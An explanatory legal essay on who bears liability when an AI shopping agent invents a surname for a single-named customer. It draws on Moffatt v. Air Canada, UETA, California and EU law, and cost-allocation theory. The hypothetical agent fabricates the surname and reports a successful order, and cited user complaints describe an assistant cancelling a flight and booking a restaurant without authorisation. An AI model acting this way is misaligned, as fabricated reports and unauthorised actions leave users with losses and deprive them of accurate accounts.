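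In an email to other legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. The tribunal handles small claims, and other courts don't have to follow it. The tribunal also had an easier question to answer, because Air Canada ran both the chatbot and the airline. Sulastri's case would be very similar if the shop had supplied her agent, but a separate company runs the agent, so the shop could reply that it never told her anything false.

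She could still use Moffatt's legal argument against the agent company. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, carelessly made a misleading statement, and caused a loss because Moffatt reasonably relied on that statement. Her claim may meet all these conditions if the agent reports a successful order under a false name and she pays for a parcel she can't collect.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The agent company therefore can't defend itself in a California lawsuit by saying that nobody told the model to invent a surname. It can still dispute the cause of the harm, argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable, or show that somebody else was partly at fault.

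Foreseeability may become the main dispute. *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, warns that autonomous systems may behave in ways that their developers and users can't foresee, so courts may struggle to apply ordinary liability rules. Still, the agent company should have expected some false surname, even though nobody could have predicted "Wijaya", because programmers have known for years that some customers have one name, and researchers have shown that models fill gaps.

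The bill doesn't create a right to compensation. Sulastri would still have to prove that the company owed her a duty, broke it and caused her loss.

### Contracts made through an agent

Sulastri may want to cancel the order. In the United States, the main law on electronic contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. It lets programs form contracts without human review and treats a program as a tool of the person who uses it, so her agent's order probably binds her. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* notes that consent like hers is still hard to locate, since it may be spread across settings and permissions accepted long before.

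Section 10 of UETA sets out what happens when something goes wrong. In the version that West Virginia enacted, the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, it has three main rules:

1. If both sides agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, that side can escape the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught.
2. A person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can escape its effect if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the error promptly, return what they received, and not have benefited from it.
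3. In all other cases, the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply.

The second rule covers "an error made by the individual". It would protect Sulastri if she had mistyped her own address into a checkout with no review page, but "Wijaya" was her agent's error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets the rule more broadly, as letting people escape transactions made by AI agents if they had no opportunity to correct a mistake. The wording better supports the narrower reading, under which she would have to rely on the law of mistake.

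Even the broad reading would only free her from the purchase. It wouldn't correct the shop's record, compensate her for the time she lost, or get her the parcel she wanted.

A review page helps the companies as well as the customer, because giving the buyer a chance to correct errors makes the sale harder to undo. If the page shows "Sulastri Wijaya" and she confirms it, her claim weakens. A page that shows only the price wouldn't give her much chance to notice an error in the name.

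States adopted UETA with simpler programs in mind, and it may not change for some time. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted it, announced its latest projects in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026). They include deed fraud and pet ownership after divorce, but not electronic agents.

### What the terms of service leave to the user

Companies that offer agents can try to shift losses to their users by contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer. The Future of Privacy Forum advises companies to consider such disclaimers, but warns that American courts may refuse to enforce one that puts all the responsibility on the user. A contract also can't remove the right under UETA's second rule to escape an error. In the EU, consumers aren't bound by unfair terms they had no chance to negotiate.

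The losses can be larger than the price of a parcel. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collects complaints about an assistant called Instinct. One user wrote that he asked it to look up a flight's cancellation terms and it cancelled the flight. Another said he had to pay a $200 fee for a restaurant booking he never authorised. These are users' own accounts. The article argues that investors are betting that users, sellers and card companies will absorb such costs.

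Terms that make users responsible for checking every entry are reasonable only if users can see the entries. Sulastri never saw the rejection or the surname that followed it, "Wijaya", so such terms would hold her responsible for a value that only the company had on record.

### Product liability and the AI Act in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules that have covered injury and property damage from defective products since 1985. According to the privacy association IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), the directive covers software, online services and AI systems, but not free, open-source software supplied outside a business. An injured customer has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

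Many summaries of the directive give the wrong starting date. The original text applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives that date. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December, so a product launched on the 9th is covered. Older products remain under the old rules unless an update changes them substantially.

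The directive would probably not help Sulastri. According to the news site EUbusiness, it covers personal injury, property damage and damage to data. ActuIA stresses that it doesn't cover lost money, and the directive's preamble adds that discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough on their own for a claim. If the parcel contained medicine and the delay made her ill, she might have a claim for the illness. She could also argue that a false surname is damage to data, but the directive is aimed at data that a product destroys or corrupts, and it is unclear whether a wrong entry in a shop's own database counts.

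The EU AI Act assigns duties but doesn't provide for compensation. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. The agent company would be the provider of Sulastri's shopping agent. Sulastri isn't a deployer, because she uses it privately. The model's developer has separate duties, including giving documentation to companies that build on the model.

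This division doesn't fit Sulastri's order well. The shop is neither a provider nor a deployer if its checkout contains no AI, and the people who wrote the protocol have no role, although both may have required the surname. An ordinary shopping agent also probably falls outside the Act's high-risk category, which has the most detailed duties. Authorities began to enforce the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Those rules would require that Sulastri be told she is dealing with an AI, which she already knows.

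The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over carelessly designed or used AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the resulting gaps and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that legislators disagree about whether to revive the rules. For now, a European customer whose only loss is financial has to rely mainly on national contract and negligence law.

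### California's right to reach a person

Under the California law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must help customers reach a human. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the company must try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. The requirement starts on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

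Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law doesn't require that the person who answers be able to override a form, but a handover is only useful if they can.

Sulastri can't use it because she lives in Hong Kong. The law covers only California residents, and it defines residence by the address on the customer's account. This definition assumes that the customer has an account. A Californian with one name may have no account because the sign-up form rejected her name, and it is unclear whether the law then protects her.

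### Making the deploying company answer

These laws leave gaps, so it helps to compare general principles for deciding who should be accountable. One principle, which *Moffatt* follows, is that a company that offers an AI to the public is accountable for what the AI does. Customers then don't have to work out which model or protocol failed, and the company that profits from the agent also pays for its mistakes. Under this principle, the agent company would be accountable in Sulastri's case.

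The best objection is that such a company may avoid paying compensation by turning away the people it was supposed to protect. Suppose it earns $1 per order, and one in twenty orders from people with a single name leads to $40 in compensation. Compensation then averages $2 for each of those orders, so the company loses money by serving these customers. It can't remove the shop's surname field, but it can program the agent to refuse anyone without a surname. Sulastri would then avoid a false record but wouldn't get her parcel, and the shop would have no reason to change anything.

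### Making the cheapest fixer answer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent accidents whenever prevention costs less than the harm. The first rule in section 10 of UETA has a similar effect, because a party that skips an agreed check bears the consequences of an error the check would have caught.

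For each possible repair *i*, let *c*ᵢ be its yearly cost and *h*ᵢ the harm that remains afterwards. The cheapest repair is the one with the lowest

*c*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ

Suppose 1,000 people with a single name order from the shop through agents each year. At present, 500 orders go through with a false surname, at an average cost of $40 each, and 500 customers give up. The agent company could add a check that stops 450 of the false entries. The shop could accept single names, which would solve the problem for everyone. If a lost order does $10 of harm, the totals are:

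| | Cost of repair | False records | Lost orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | $0 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| The agent company adds a check | $2,000 | $2,000 | $9,500 | $13,500 |
| The shop accepts single names | $12,000 | $0 | $0 | $12,000 |

The shop is the cheapest fixer here, but only by a small margin. The agent company becomes the cheapest if the harm per lost order falls below about $8.40. At $5, for example, the second total falls to $8,750.

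This illustrates the principle's main weakness. The result depends on how much harm exclusion does, which is hard to express in money, and on repair costs that only the companies know. Each company has a reason to exaggerate its own repair costs. A court would have to settle these figures after the event, when Sulastri just wants her money back. The calculation also treats her right to a correct record as a cost to weigh against others, which the Brussels court refused to do.

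### Sharing responsibility along the supply chain

Sulastri can order under her own name only if every layer of software accepts it, so several companies may each have to change their software. This is the strongest argument for shared responsibility, because if only one company is held accountable, the others have no reason to change theirs.

Responsibility shared among many companies can end up with none of them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), borrowing the phrase from work on governments. If Sulastri lost $60 and three companies each owed her a third, she would have to make three claims for $20, possibly in three countries, and few people would bother to do that.

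Article 82 of the GDPR gives a partial answer. If several companies are responsible for the same harm from the unlawful handling of someone's data, each is liable to that person for all of it, and the one that pays can recover the others' shares. Sulastri would need only one claim, and the companies, which have the logs and the lawyers, would argue among themselves about their shares. A company isn't liable if it proves that it wasn't responsible in any way. The article applies only to companies that handle her data, though, so the people who wrote a protocol usually wouldn't be covered.

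### Applying the principles to Sulastri's order

The three principles give different answers to each part of the problem:

| What has to happen | The deploying company answers | The cheapest fixer answers | Responsibility is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone compensates Sulastri for the refused parcel | The agent company | The agent company, which could have asked her one question | The agent company pays her and recovers part from the shop |
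| Someone removes "Wijaya" from the records | The agent company has to ask the others | The shop, which can edit the order and notify the courier | Each company corrects its own copy |
| Someone removes the surname requirement | Nobody has to | The shop, or the protocol's authors if many shops share the rule | Each company changes its own layer |

Holding the company that deployed the agent accountable is a good way to get users compensated but a poor way to get the problem fixed. That company is the obvious one for Sulastri to approach, and it could have prevented the false entry whatever the checkout required, because the agent could always have reported that the order couldn't go through. The shop's surname requirement doesn't excuse making one up, but it is a good reason for the shop to pay part of the cost, especially if its error message prompted the agent to try again.

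If the agent had stopped and told her the truth, it would have done nothing wrong, but she still couldn't have bought anything. Responsibility for excluding her would lie with whoever imposed the rule. Testing each layer separately can show who that was:

- If the shop's interface and the protocol both accepted a blank, but the agent invented a surname anyway, the agent company should bear the whole cost.
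- If the protocol allowed a blank and only the shop's database refused it, the shop should answer for the exclusion and recover what it can from its supplier.
- If the database allowed a blank but the protocol required a surname, the protocol's authors should change it. Sulastri has no contract with them, so pressure would have to come from the shops and agent companies that use the protocol.

The responsibility of the model's developer is harder to judge. The developer can't know every form the model will fill in, but it can test how often the model makes up missing details. If it did this and warned its customers, an agent company that ignored the warning has little reason to blame it. If it skipped these tests and still advertised the model as reliable for placing orders, it should bear some of the cost.

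Sulastri shouldn't have to pay anything unless she saw the invented surname and approved it. Even then, a customer who reads English poorly, or who has had to accept such entries for years to complete forms, may have had little choice.

### The records each party would need

None of these allocations works without evidence. Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that regulators need to update their standards for audit trails to cover logs that AI generates, so that buying through agents can't hide misconduct behind poor documentation. For a dispute about a name or address, the useful records are:

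| Party | Records to keep | What they would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sulastri | Her request, the agent's questions, her answers and the confirmation | What she authorised, and whether she saw the surname |
| Agent company | Every rejected and accepted entry with its source, the exact tool definition, and the versions of the model and its instructions | Whether the agent copied, altered or invented the surname |
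| Model developer | Test results for missing details, and warnings to customers | What it knew about the risk and whom it told |
| Protocol authors | Dated versions of the schema, with a reason for each required field and any complaints | When the rule began, and when they learned that it excluded people |
| Shop | The order as it arrived, the error message it sent, later edits, and its rule for single names | Whether its own software changed the name or prompted a false one |
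| Database supplier | The column's rules, their history, and requests to change them | Whether the shop could have accepted a blank |
| Courier | The printed label and the driver's reason for refusing delivery | Whether the false surname caused the loss |

The records need a common order number and precise times, or nobody can match the agent's second attempt with the shop's rejection. The shop should store the order before any program cleans it up. Otherwise, a surname that the shop's software added would look as if the agent had entered it.

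These logs contain personal details, and the GDPR doesn't allow companies to keep them indefinitely. An agent company can reduce the risk by deleting most of the conversation after the period for returns and claims ends, but keeping a note that the surname had no source. That note would help the company count invented names without storing everything its customers said.

Sulastri should be able to get copies too. The GDPR gives people access to their own data, and under UETA a company can't enforce an electronic record against someone it prevented from storing or printing that record. A company that keeps poor records may also lose a case it could have defended. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted the figure Moffatt remembered from a phone call.
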